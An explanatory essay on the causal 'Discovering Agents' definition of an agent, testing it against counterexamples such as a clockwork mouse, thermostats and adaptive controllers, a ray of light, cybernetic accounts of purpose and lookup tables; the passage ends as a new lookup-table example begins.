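# Counterexamples to defining agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change

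## What does the definition say, and what would count as a counterexample?

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal. People are the standard example. Animals, firms and some computer programs are also generally counted as agents, and rocks are not, but it is hard to state a rule that separates the two groups. Economists can usually skip this problem because, in a textbook model, they specify the agents at the start and give each one a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Someone who meets an unfamiliar system has no such list of agents.

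*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The one-line definition of an agent is the adaptation criterion. A counterexample can be a false positive, a system that meets the definition but doesn't seem to be an agent, or a false negative, a system that seems to be an agent but doesn't meet the definition. Proposed counterexamples have to be judged carefully because the one-line definition summarizes a formal procedure with stricter conditions, and the procedure is supported by a theorem with its own assumptions.

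### Moved by reasons

The definition is motivated by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that agents are systems moved by reasons. For example, a firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in profit, and it would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were widened.

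Kenton and colleagues also use the rock to argue against defining agency by what a system actually does. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed that a system is an agent if one can describe its behaviour more briefly by citing an objective. Kenton and colleagues raised two problems with this. A system with a single left-or-right choice has a description so short that citing an objective could not shorten it. And a rock that does its job perfectly may count as an agent, since it behaves just as the objective would predict. The adaptation criterion avoids both problems by considering what the system would do if things were different. But nobody can apply it just by watching the system; one has to change something, or at least work out what would happen if one did.

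### Values and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs to specify exactly what has to change. A causal graph represents a system as variables joined by arrows, one for each direct influence. We can use experiments to find arrows that we can't identify by observation alone. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of smoke and fire, which occur together even though making smoke with a machine doesn't start a fire. Levine defines intervening on a variable as replacing the rule that normally governs it while leaving every other rule alone.

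A variable's mechanism is the rule for how it depends on its direct causes, which is distinct from the value it takes. A fair die's mechanism gives each face a one in six chance, and its value on a particular throw might be four. Loading the die changes its mechanism, while turning it by hand to show a different face changes only its value.

Kenton and colleagues draw an extra node for the mechanism of every ordinary ("object-level") variable, and they allow arrows from one mechanism to another. Causal modellers commonly forbid such arrows, treating mechanisms as independent. The physical law that links altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in every country, however much the altitudes differ, and it does not change in response to other laws. A policy is the mechanism of the variable that records what the agent does, and it depends on other mechanisms. A firm's pricing rule,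 for instance, depends on the rule by which customers respond to prices. Agency therefore appears in the graph as a violation of the usual independence.

### The mouse

In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

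A mouse that heads right can reach the right square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of success is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for heading left. If the cheese's mechanism changes so that q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, heading right succeeds with probability 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 and heading left with probability 0.70, so left becomes the better choice. In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice flips whenever exactly one of the two probabilities crosses one half.

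| Mouse lands where it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Heading right succeeds | Heading left succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

On very slippery ice (the third row), a clever mouse aims away from the cheese and counts on slipping. In the last row, moving some of the cheese, from 0.9 to 0.6, leaves the best choice unchanged, so a perfectly rational mouse behaves as before. A system's failure to respond to one change is therefore weak evidence against its agency. The tester has to find a change that would give the system a reason to act differently.

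### Why the system must be able to learn of the change

Suppose somebody moves the cheese for a single morning, after the mouse has settled into heading right. The mouse still heads right and will probably miss the cheese. This doesn't show that the mouse fails to adapt, because it had no chance to know about the change. A firm that never hears about its customers' new habits keeps its old price for the same reason. Game theorists distinguish pre-policy interventions, which the players know about when they choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for the players to respond. Only pre-policy interventions bear on the adaptation criterion. They correspond to mechanism interventions, which change the rule behind a variable and give the system a chance to learn of the change and respond. Levine describes a related theorem about agents and their models of the world,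 in which the agent also knows which intervention is in force before it responds with a policy.

If the subject is a person, the tester can explain what has changed. For the mouse, Kenton and colleagues imagine that the tester puts it on the ice many times, keeps the new cheese probability in force throughout, lets it learn from earlier rounds, and records its policy once learning has settled. A change in only one later round is an intervention on a value, and the mouse cannot adapt to it.

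Repetition also explains how an arrow from one mechanism to another arises physically. The paper's example is a gambling machine with several arms. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on the payout in the first, which depends on the machine's payout rule. If the diagram omits the first round, it has a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that this picture treats policies as slow to change, while people can switch policy after a single event. He is right about people, but the objection concerns how to draw the arrows, since someone who switches at once has still responded to the new rule. How long the tester should wait is harder to settle, because with enough time somebody else may respond on the system's behalf. For example, a thermostat's engineers would have built it differently for a different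 heater. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the design, training or evolution that produced it.

### From a response to a goal

An arrow into a policy shows that the policy responds to something, but not why it does. The full test is a formal procedure meant to find the reason by experiment.

The tester first takes each pair of mechanisms, holds all the others fixed, and varies one of the two to see whether the other changes. If it does, the tester draws an arrow from the first to the second. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which mechanisms are policies. In the mouse example, this gives two arrows into the mouse's policy, one from how icy the floor is and one from how the cheese is placed.

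Then comes the sorting. Take an arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the policy behind an action D. The arrow is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. The policy still responds to W's mechanism after the tester has cut W's effects on everything downstream of it.
2. The policy no longer responds to W's mechanism after the tester has cut the effects of D.

The tester cuts a variable's effects by replacing the mechanism of each variable it directly influences with one that does not depend on that second variable's causes. These cuts are also mechanism interventions, so the system must be able to learn of them.

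The first condition separates ends from means. Suppose the tester hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse lands. Position mattered to the mouse only as a way to get cheese, so it no longer has a reason to care how slippery the floor is. Its policy stops responding to the ice, and the arrow from the ice fails the condition. The arrow from the cheese passes automatically, because nothing in this model lies downstream of getting the cheese.

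The second condition is the disconnection check, in which the mouse's final square is random whatever the mouse does. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to head one way or the other, so if it was acting for reasons, its policy stops responding to the cheese's position. Leventov pointed out that the paper's prose explanation of this condition is confusing, but the formal definition clearly requires the response to stop.

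A clockwork mouse shows why the check is needed. A lever connects the cheese dispenser to the toy's steering, so the toy heads left whenever the dispenser's setting favours the left. Changing the setting changes the toy's policy, so the toy literally meets the criterion of adapting to a change in what its actions bring about. But if the toy's final square becomes random, the lever still turns the steering as before. The arrow from the setting to the policy is therefore not terminal, and the full test finds no agent. In the plain-language summary of *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe terminal edges by the first condition alone, so a reader who relied on that summary would count the mouse as an agent.

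The check can also exclude a creature that we would want to count as an agent. A live mouse that has learned from long experience that its steering does nothing may keep turning toward the cheese, since turning has no downside. The algorithm removes the edge if even one response persists after the cut, so this mouse would not count as an agent, although the adaptation criterion alone gives no reason to exclude it.

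The terminal edges determine how each variable is classified. A variable whose mechanism has a terminal edge coming in is a decision, one whose mechanism has a terminal edge going out is a utility, and everything else is chance. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse's world, the heading is the decision, getting the cheese is the utility, and the position is chance. In a plain chain where X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agent. The tester doesn't need to know in advance who the agent is or what it wants. The procedure gives only a yes-or-no verdict. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, later criticised this, along with the lack of any definition of what makes a variable a mechanism.

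The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. The paper's example uses three, which are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility, because a designer who knew that people would measure temperature on another scale would have drawn a different blueprint. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, accordingly describe the algorithm as working from a given set of variables. A counterexample must therefore list its variables. It is not a serious problem for the definition that a thermometer can be classified as a decision, since somebody did decide on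 it.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure makes no mistakes under five assumptions, and their proof shows what each assumption is for. The theorem starts from a game in which every decision and utility already has the correct label and owner. Someone who couldn't see the labels but could experiment on the game would recover all of them using the procedure.

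The procedure can find a real decision only if the decision affects something its agent cares about. One assumption therefore requires each connected cluster of decisions and utilities to belong to exactly one agent and contain at least one decision and one utility. This guarantees a path from the decision to a utility of the same agent. Another assumption lets the tester install any deterministic rule linking any variable to its causes. The tester can then copy the action along the path, so that one action yields a utility of 1 and the other 0, and then reverse the rule.

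The reversal shows up in behaviour only if the agent switches, so every agent is assumed to play a best response (the policy with the highest expected utility) in every situation and under every set of mechanism interventions. This is a strong assumption because it presupposes that the agent learns of each change, understands it and acts on it without error.

Next the tester cuts the action off from its effects. All policies are now equally good, so an agent could switch between them for no reason, which would make the disconnection check remove a genuine edge. A tie-breaking assumption prevents this by requiring an agent with several equally good policies to always take the first in a fixed order. The live mouse that kept turning toward the cheese violates this assumption.

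To rule out labelling a non-decision variable as a decision, the proof relies on the last assumption, that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. According to the proof, the first condition may let through an edge into a non-decision, but the disconnection check will remove it "by Assumption 4". The absence of false positives is therefore assumed, and the theorem gives no independent reason to believe that the mechanisms of rivers, markets or machines never have incoming terminal edges.

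Before stating its five assumptions, the paper gives a weaker set of conditions under which the algorithm finds every real decision: the graph includes the utility or a variable on the way to it, that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, some available change would alter the best policy, and the policy can respond. The paper acknowledges in brackets that under these conditions the algorithm "may generate false positives".

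"Discovering Agents" tests only one of its assumptions against examples, the one about clusters, and calls the others more benign. In one example, a human and a robot share a single utility, and the procedure merges them into one agent. In the other, a red player's action affects only a blue player's payoff, while the blue player's action affects the red player's. Because the red player's action has no path to the red player's own payoff, the procedure classifies both that action and that payoff as chance variables and misses a real decision-maker. These examples are fair, but the premise about terminal edges is less benign than the paper suggests, because any convincing false positive of the full test would violate it.

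### Three targets

A counterexample can therefore target three different things, and a counterexample meant for one of them often applies to a different one instead. Kenton drew the first distinction in a 2022 forum post, also titled *Discovering Agents*. The post gives the one-line version as an informal characterisation and places the formal definition in the procedure for causal discovery.

The adaptation criterion is the easiest to find a counterexample to. A counterexample would be something that clearly isn't an agent but changes its policy when the effects of its actions change, or something that clearly is an agent but doesn't. The clockwork mouse is a counterexample to this criterion but not to the full test.

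A false positive under the full test must also have a terminal edge, which means its response has to stop when its actions no longer matter. False negatives can arise more easily, because a system that seems to be an agent can also fail the disconnection check. The red player, an example from the paper that proposes the definition, is a false negative of this kind.

Neither sort of example refutes the theorem, which is a conditional statement and would be undermined only by an error in its proof. A case that violates one of the assumptions limits where the theorem applies, and this matters more if such cases are common. For example, the guarantee does not hold when two agents have the same utility, and people often share goals. In the theorem, "false positive" means a mismatch with labels already given in the game, whereas a critic uses it to mean a mismatch with considered judgement about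 what is an agent. The theorem gives no reason to reject that judgement.

Whether a case counts as a counterexample depends on what "agent" is supposed to mean. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later work by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including several of the same authors, takes agency to mean goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to push the world in some particular direction. By that standard, a system isn't a counterexample just because it lacks consciousness or moral responsibility. Leventov suggested replacing "agent" with "consequentialist", because readers bring too many theories of their own to the older term. This would make some false negatives less serious, since a person acting from habit may well be an agent without acting as a consequentialist at that moment, but it wouldn't help with a false positive that has no goal at all.

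A system is also not a counterexample just because nobody could carry out the experiment on it, as with an ant colony or a national economy. Tom Everitt, another co-author, replied to critics in the LessWrong discussion that the experiment only has to be possible in principle to make arguments about agency precise. But Kenton and colleagues still require that it be fully clear how to measure and set every variable, including mechanisms. If nobody can say what it would mean to change what a system's actions do while leaving the system itself alone, the full test doesn't classify the system at all, correctly or incorrectly.

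## Does a thermostat, or a ray of light, count as an agent?

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room got cold, making the room colder. Because its policy doesn't change, it isn't an agent under the adaptation criterion.

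Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same definition and exclude thermostats for the same reason. But a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts the thermostat among the most basic agents, the "simple reflex agents", which respond to what they currently sense by following fixed rules. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe that classification but adopt a narrower notion, on which an agent compares the likely consequences of its options. MacDermott and colleagues take a position in between, ranking the thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human.

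This disagreement limits what the thermostat can show about the definition. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that the philosophers and biologists who debated goals in the twentieth century mostly assumed they could already tell which systems had goals, and tested their theories against those judgements. People share no such judgement about the thermostat. Two other questions are more useful. Does the reason for excluding the thermostat also apply to better controllers? And does the definition distinguish a controller from a physical process that nobody would call an agent?

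### What the designers add

Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because that larger system adapts. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to turn the heater on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

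The larger system can also pass the full test. Suppose the variables are the heater's setting, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort. If people came to prefer 16°C, the designers would supply a different switching rule. If the heater had no effect on the room, the designers would have no reason to fit the rule to anyone's preferences, and their response would stop, provided that they choose between equally useless rules in a fixed way. The edge from comfort to the switching rule is therefore terminal.

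This result is correct but unsurprising, since the larger system includes people. It doesn't tell us whether the thermostat has a purpose of its own. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, makes a related point about theories that try to explain purpose in purely mechanical terms. Such theories can't appeal to a designer's intentions, because an intention is itself a purposive notion. Kenton and colleagues have a partial answer to this, because they can apply their test to the designers too, and the designers adapt without help from anyone else. So the reply does move the question elsewhere, but to a place where it has an answer. (An inherited reflex is less straightforward, since natural selection takes the place of the designers.)

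A bigger problem is that the reply applies to almost anything that someone has made or chosen. Suppose a plumber had chosen Kenton and colleagues' pipe-blocking rock from a pile because of its size. The plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together adapt, just as the thermostat and its designers do. But a thermostat seems more like an agent than even a carefully chosen rock. The creation-process reply doesn't explain this difference, which must have something to do with how the thermostat works.

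A device's behaviour can also conflict with its designers' goals. Tugby reports an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) of a weapon whose workings direct it at innocent victims, against its designer's intention. Including the creation process tells us what the designer wanted, but someone running away from the weapon would care more about what it is tracking. Similarly, a thermostat that came together by accident would control a room as well as one from a factory, though it would have no designers who could have adapted.

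### A controller whose output adapts

An ordinary thermostat only turns a heater on and off. Many other controllers adjust their output based on the sum of past errors, which engineers call integral control. The following example is invented and uses simple numbers.

It is 10°C outside, and the controller's target for the room is 20°C. The heater's power ranges from 0 to 20 units, and each unit warms the room by 2°C relative to the air outside. Once a minute, the controller measures how far the room falls short of the target and adds a tenth of the shortfall to the power. If the room is too warm, it subtracts a tenth of the excess. The room is assumed to reach its new temperature within the minute.

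At zero power, the room is at 10°C and the shortfall is 10 degrees, so the power rises to 1 unit. The room warms to 12°C, the shortfall drops to 8 degrees, and the power rises to 1.8 units. The power keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps and settles at 5 units, where 10 + 2 × power = 20 and the shortfall is zero. If someone installs a weaker heater that adds only 1 degree per unit, the same procedure brings the power to 10 units.

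The controller therefore acts differently when its actions have different effects, and it does so in the way needed to keep the room at 20°C. It is less obvious whether its policy has changed. One could say that it hasn't, because the control law (add a tenth of the shortfall) is the same with both heaters. Similarly, a driver who always brakes at red lights will brake more often in a town with more red lights while following the same rule.

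However, Kenton and colleagues measure their mouse's policy after its learning has settled. If we treat each minute as a round and measure the controller the same way, its settled policy is 5 units with one heater and 10 with the other. The mouse may also have a fixed rule for learning from earlier rounds, and nobody treats that as a reason to deny that it adapts. So if the mouse meets the adaptation criterion, the controller seems to meet it too.

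The controller would still fail with the reversed heater. If each unit of power cooled the room by 1 degree, the first unit would lower the temperature to 9°C and increase the shortfall to 11 degrees, so the controller would keep adding power until it reached 20 units and the room reached −10°C. But the criterion doesn't require a system to cope with every change, and people don't either.

### Disconnecting the heater

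The full test gives a different result. In a model whose only variables are the power and the room's temperature, the settled power responds to the temperature's mechanism. Nothing in the model is downstream of the temperature, so only the disconnection check remains.

Suppose the tester holds the room at 15°C whatever the heater does. The room stays 5 degrees too cold, so the controller adds half a unit of power each minute until it reaches the maximum of 20. If the tester holds the room at 25°C instead, the power falls to zero. The controller still responds to the temperature even though the heater can no longer change it, so the edge is not terminal and the full test finds no agent.

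This calculation depends on how one reads the check. The tester has to vary the temperature's mechanism, but also has to cut the temperature off from the power, which replaces that mechanism. Kenton and colleagues don't explain how to do both. The calculation above assumes the tester varies the mechanism among rules that ignore the power, such as "always 15°C" and "always 25°C". On another reading, the tester would choose one such rule and keep it. That would leave nothing to vary, and any system that responded to something it directly affected would pass automatically.

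The proof of the paper's theorem supports the first reading because it includes the claim that no change to the rule governing the utility will make the agent switch after the cut. That claim only makes sense if the rule can still change.

We can also avoid the ambiguity by adding a variable for the heat that reaches the room. The tester fixes this heat so that it always warms the room to 5°C above the outside temperature, whatever the power is, and changes the weather. When it is 10°C outside, the room is at 15°C and the power rises to its maximum. When it is 20°C outside, the room is at 25°C and the power drops to zero. The controller fails again, and this time the tester has cut one mechanism and varied another.

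The check excludes this controller for a good reason. A person who knew that the heater was disconnected would see no point in turning it up on a cold day. The controller can't detect the disconnection, so it responds to the cold in the same way whether or not that does any good.

### A controller that copes with a reversed heater

The reversed heater was the original reason for excluding the thermostat, but engineers can build controllers that handle this kind of reversal. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that a controller can stabilise a simple system even if its design doesn't specify which way its actions will move the system.

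Let x be how far the system is from its target and let u be the controller's push. Suppose that x changes at the rate x + bu, where b is either +1 or −1. Without any push, x grows exponentially. If b is +1, the controller has to push against the error, and if b is −1, it has to push in the same direction as the error. A standard version of Nussbaum's idea uses two equations:

- u = k² cos(k) × x
- rate of change of k = x²

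The first equation sets the push to a multiple of the error. The second makes k grow while there is any error, and faster when the error is large. As k grows, the multiplier k² cos(k) swings between positive and negative values, and the swings get bigger. The controller therefore pushes one way, then harder the other way, and so on. Once it is pushing hard enough in the right direction, the error shrinks to zero, and k and the multiplier stop changing.

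A short argument shows that this always works. The rate of change of x²/2 is x times the rate of change of x, which comes to (1 + b k² cos k) x². Since x² is the rate of change of k, we can integrate over k. If k starts at zero, then

x²/2 = (its starting value) + k + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k).

If k grew without limit, the term b k² sin k would swing further and further below zero, whether b was +1 or −1. Eventually it would outweigh the other terms and make x²/2 negative, which is impossible. So k must stop growing, which it can do only if the error dies away.

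For example, suppose x starts at 1 and k at 0. When b is +1, k stops at about 2.8 and the multiplier settles at about −7.4, so the controller pushes against the error. When b is −1, the error first grows to about seven times its starting size. Then k stops at about 6.1 and the multiplier settles at about +37, so the controller pushes in the same direction as the error.

This controller is a clearer case of adaptation than the room heater. The rule it settles on for choosing actions from observations changed sign because the effect of its action changed sign. Its designers didn't have to know which way the effect would go, so we can find the adaptation without including the process that created the controller. Anyone who says the thermostat isn't an agent because it can't cope with a reversed heater needs a different reason for excluding this controller.

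The disconnection check provides one, on the same reading as before. Suppose the tester makes the error x decay in proportion to e^(−t), where t is time, whatever the controller does. If x starts at 1, k rises from 0 to 0.5 and the multiplier settles at about 0.22. If x starts at 2, k rises from 0 to 2 and the multiplier settles at about −1.66. The controller settles on a different policy in each case, though neither policy affects the error. It fails the full test because it still responds after being disconnected.

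But a controller could pass with a small change, such as adding a fault detector to the room heater. The detector occasionally nudges the power up or down and compares the nudges with the temperature readings. If many nudges in a row have made no difference, it switches the heater off. Apart from the nudges, the power still settles at 5 units with the strong heater and 10 with the weak one. When the tester disconnects the heater, the power settles at zero, whether the room is at 15°C or 25°C. Because the power now stops responding to the temperature when the heater is disconnected, the full test classifies the power as a decision and the temperature as a utility.

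Defenders of the full test could accept this result, because the improved controller behaves just like an ideal agent that wants the room at 20°C and turns off a useless heater. But someone who was sure the original controller was not an agent is unlikely to change their mind because of a fault detector. For that person, the improved controller is a false positive for both the full test and the adaptation criterion.

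### A ray of light

Light also seems to adapt, and nobody designed it. According to a principle due to the seventeenth-century mathematician Pierre de Fermat, light travelling between two points takes the quickest path. (Strictly, the principle only requires that small changes to the path make almost no difference to the time. With some curved mirrors, the path that light takes is slower than its neighbours.)

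Suppose a lamp hangs 1 metre above the surface of a tank of water, and some of its light reaches a point 1 metre below the surface and 1 metre to the side. That light crosses the surface about 59 centimetres to the side of the lamp, whereas a straight line would cross at 50 centimetres. The bent path is faster because light travels about 1.33 times more slowly in water than in air, and the bent path covers more of the sideways distance in air. If we replace the water with glass, in which light travels 1.5 times more slowly than in air, the crossing moves to about 62 centimetres.

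If we treat light's path as its policy and its arrival time as the outcome, light seems to meet the adaptation criterion. Changing the material that light passes through changes how the path affects the arrival time, and the path changes in a way that saves time.

But replacing the water with glass changes both how long each path takes and how much light bends at the surface. To find out whether light takes a path because of when it will arrive, we have to change the arrival time without changing the surface. Suppose a recorder at the destination adds a one-second delay for any light that crossed the surface at 59 centimetres. Light that crossed anywhere else would then have an earlier recorded arrival. A courier paid by the recorded time would change route, but the light would still cross at 59 centimetres. The full test would detect at its first step that the path doesn't respond to the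 mechanism of the recorded time, so there would be no edge to examine further.

The recorder doesn't change light's travel time, which is what light minimises. But nobody can change how long light takes along a path without changing the material it passes through, and the material is what bends it. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to set each mechanism, so the full test can't handle travel time as a variable if we can't change it separately. Either way, the test doesn't classify light as an agent.

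Light also looks more purposeful than it is because we chose the destination. A lamp shines in all directions, and the ray that reaches our point through glass left the lamp at a different angle from the one that reaches it through water. If we keep a laser aimed at the 59-centimetre mark and replace the water with glass, the beam misses the point by about 5 centimetres because its aim doesn't change to make up for the glass.

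The same reasoning applies to other physical processes that seem to seek a minimum. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, and if we tilt the bowl, it comes to rest somewhere else. But the marble responds only to the slope beneath it, not to the consequences of where it stops. If we rig the bowl so that a marble at the lowest point sets off an explosive, the marble still rolls there.

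### Purpose as feedback

Attempts to distinguish torpedoes and thermostats from marbles are much older than the adaptation criterion. The best-known early one is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for anti-aircraft guns that was supposed to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The essay became one of the founding documents of cybernetics, which studied control in both machines and living things.

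Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define the goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They say that not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards any final state. People can use a gun to hit a target, but they can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, has a purpose built in, because signals from the target correct its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this negative feedback, because the remaining error controls what the machine does next.

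This approach distinguishes a thermostat from an ordinary clock, which the creation-process reply fails to do. Clockmakers would have built clocks differently if the day were longer, so a clock together with its makers adapts just as much as a thermostat together with its designers. But a thermostat uses feedback to correct errors in the room's temperature, and an ordinary clock has no such feedback for correcting errors in the time.

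But feedback is a response to errors, and the rule for responding can stay the same forever, whereas adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense changes the rule. A thermostat has feedback but doesn't adapt. A snake's strike could be an example of the reverse. Rosenblueth and colleagues say it is probably too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way, but a snake that kept missing and learned to aim differently would adapt, even though no single strike involved feedback. Kenton and colleagues say their definition may be read as either an alternative to the cybernetic one or an elaboration of it. The two treat the thermostat so differently that it is better to see them as alternatives.

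The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the essay's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor noted that a perfectly still object would then count as behaving whenever the things around it moved. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the term. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in almost any mutual relationship.

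The definition of a goal also seems to require that the other object or event exists. Someone who digs for treasure that nobody buried has a purpose, but there is no treasure to send back signals. A related problem arises when the goal exists but the system never reaches it. The 1943 essay describes a machine that chases a moving light but overcorrects, missing by more each time. It presumably still has the goal of hitting the light. As Tugby explains, the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued in 1963 that behavioural theories of this kind can identify a goal only from past cases in which similar behaviour succeeded.

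We could drop the requirement that the system reaches its goal, but Scheffler saw that this creates another problem. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird. Because the cat catches nothing, an observer can't tell which goal it has.

### What the cat would do

The natural response is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it. The adaptation criterion also concerns what a system would do if things were different, so it might share this proposal's difficulties.

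Tugby describes two counterexamples. In the first, a cat is hunting a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon just then, and it would lose interest and not catch the mouse. In the second, which comes from Scheffler, the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although cream isn't why it is crouching at the hole. The first case suggests that the proposal misses real goals, and the second that it adds goals the cat doesn't have. One could exclude the salmon case by adding "unless there is an obstacle", but Tugby argues that this doesn't help, because nobody could list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the proposal means only that the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it.

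The adaptation criterion handles the cream case better because the tester changes what crouching achieves, rather than putting cream in front of the cat. Suppose the tester covers the hole with wire mesh and gives the cat time to learn that no mouse can get through. If the cat stops crouching there, it was probably there for the mice. If the tester instead makes sure there is never any cream in the house and the cat keeps crouching, it probably wasn't there for the cream.

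The salmon remains a problem for the full test, because an experiment can change what the cat wants as well as what its actions do. To find a response in the first place, the tester needs only one change that works properly, so others can go wrong. But in the disconnection check, a single leftover response removes the edge, so the full test will miss a real goal if just one of the tester's changes happens to distract or frighten the cat after its actions have stopped mattering.

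### Nagel's unhitched governor

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the feedback approach further. According to Okasha, Nagel's 1977 account requires that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points (plasticity), that it makes up for disturbances (persistence), and that its variables are independent of one another in a way Nagel called orthogonality. Nagel's main example was the system that keeps the water content of human blood at about 90%.

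The third requirement is meant to exclude cases like the marble, which meets the first two because it can reach the bottom of the bowl from any side and rolls back if we push it away. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau finds a counterexample to each of several interpretations of this requirement. If it means that at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity affects it and so does the air temperature, which changes the length of the band. If it means that there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath qualifies, because both gravity and the magnet pull it back.

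One could also require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes the pendulums, but it also excludes most real goal-directed systems, because they match the restoring force to the disturbance. When the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised Nagel's account, Nagel replied with a more careful version that requires the forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about.

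Nagel illustrated this with the Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outwards as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If we unhitch the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. The balance between them comes from how the machine is put together, and no law of nature guarantees it by itself. Bedau replies that the marble and the bowl also meet Nagel's condition, because if we smash the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back to the middle.

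Nagel's example resembles the disconnection check but removes a different link, the one through which the engine moves the governor's arms. The disconnection check would detach the arms from the steam valve, so that they kept spinning but no longer affected the engine. The arms would still swing outwards whenever the engine sped up, so the governor fails the full test for the same reason as the room controller, although Nagel counts it as goal-directed.

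The full test handles the marble better than Nagel's condition does, because it needs no requirement about complexity or independent forces. It excludes the marble because where the marble stops doesn't depend on what stopping there leads to. But it also excludes the governor, the room controller and the thermostat, which were the cybernetic theorists' standard examples of purpose in a machine. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition can solve the problem, and that an account of goals has to refer to what is good. The marble alone doesn't establish this, since a causal experiment can exclude the marble without any judgement about what is good. The governor better supports Bedau's argument, because anyone who thinks the governor has a goal needs another way to distinguish it from the marble.

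## Can a lookup table pass the test?

A lookup table pairs each possible input with an output. A device that runs on one finds the row matching its input and does what that row specifies, without predicting anything or comparing options. If such a device can pass the full test, passing doesn't require prediction or comparison. Whether it can pass depends on what the table takes as input.

### A table frozen after training

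The smallest table in the mouse's world has one row, "head right". Suppose someone found it by trial and error while the cheese was usually on the right, and then stopped changing it. If the tester moves the cheese to the left, the device still heads right. Its policy doesn't respond to any mechanism, so it isn't an agent under the adaptation criterion or the full test.

A device that can see the cheese needs two rows: head left if the cheese is on the left, and head right if it is on the right. It gets the cheese more often, but its policy, the two rows together, is still fixed. The tester can expose this by making the ice carry the device to the square opposite the one it chose. The device still heads towards the cheese, so it misses every time.

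Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Training usually ends with a frozen policy, which would be different only if the developers retrained it in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

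### A table with sixteen entries

A frozen table can do much better if its input includes the rules of its environment. The following invented example uses the deterministic rules that the theorem allows the tester to install.

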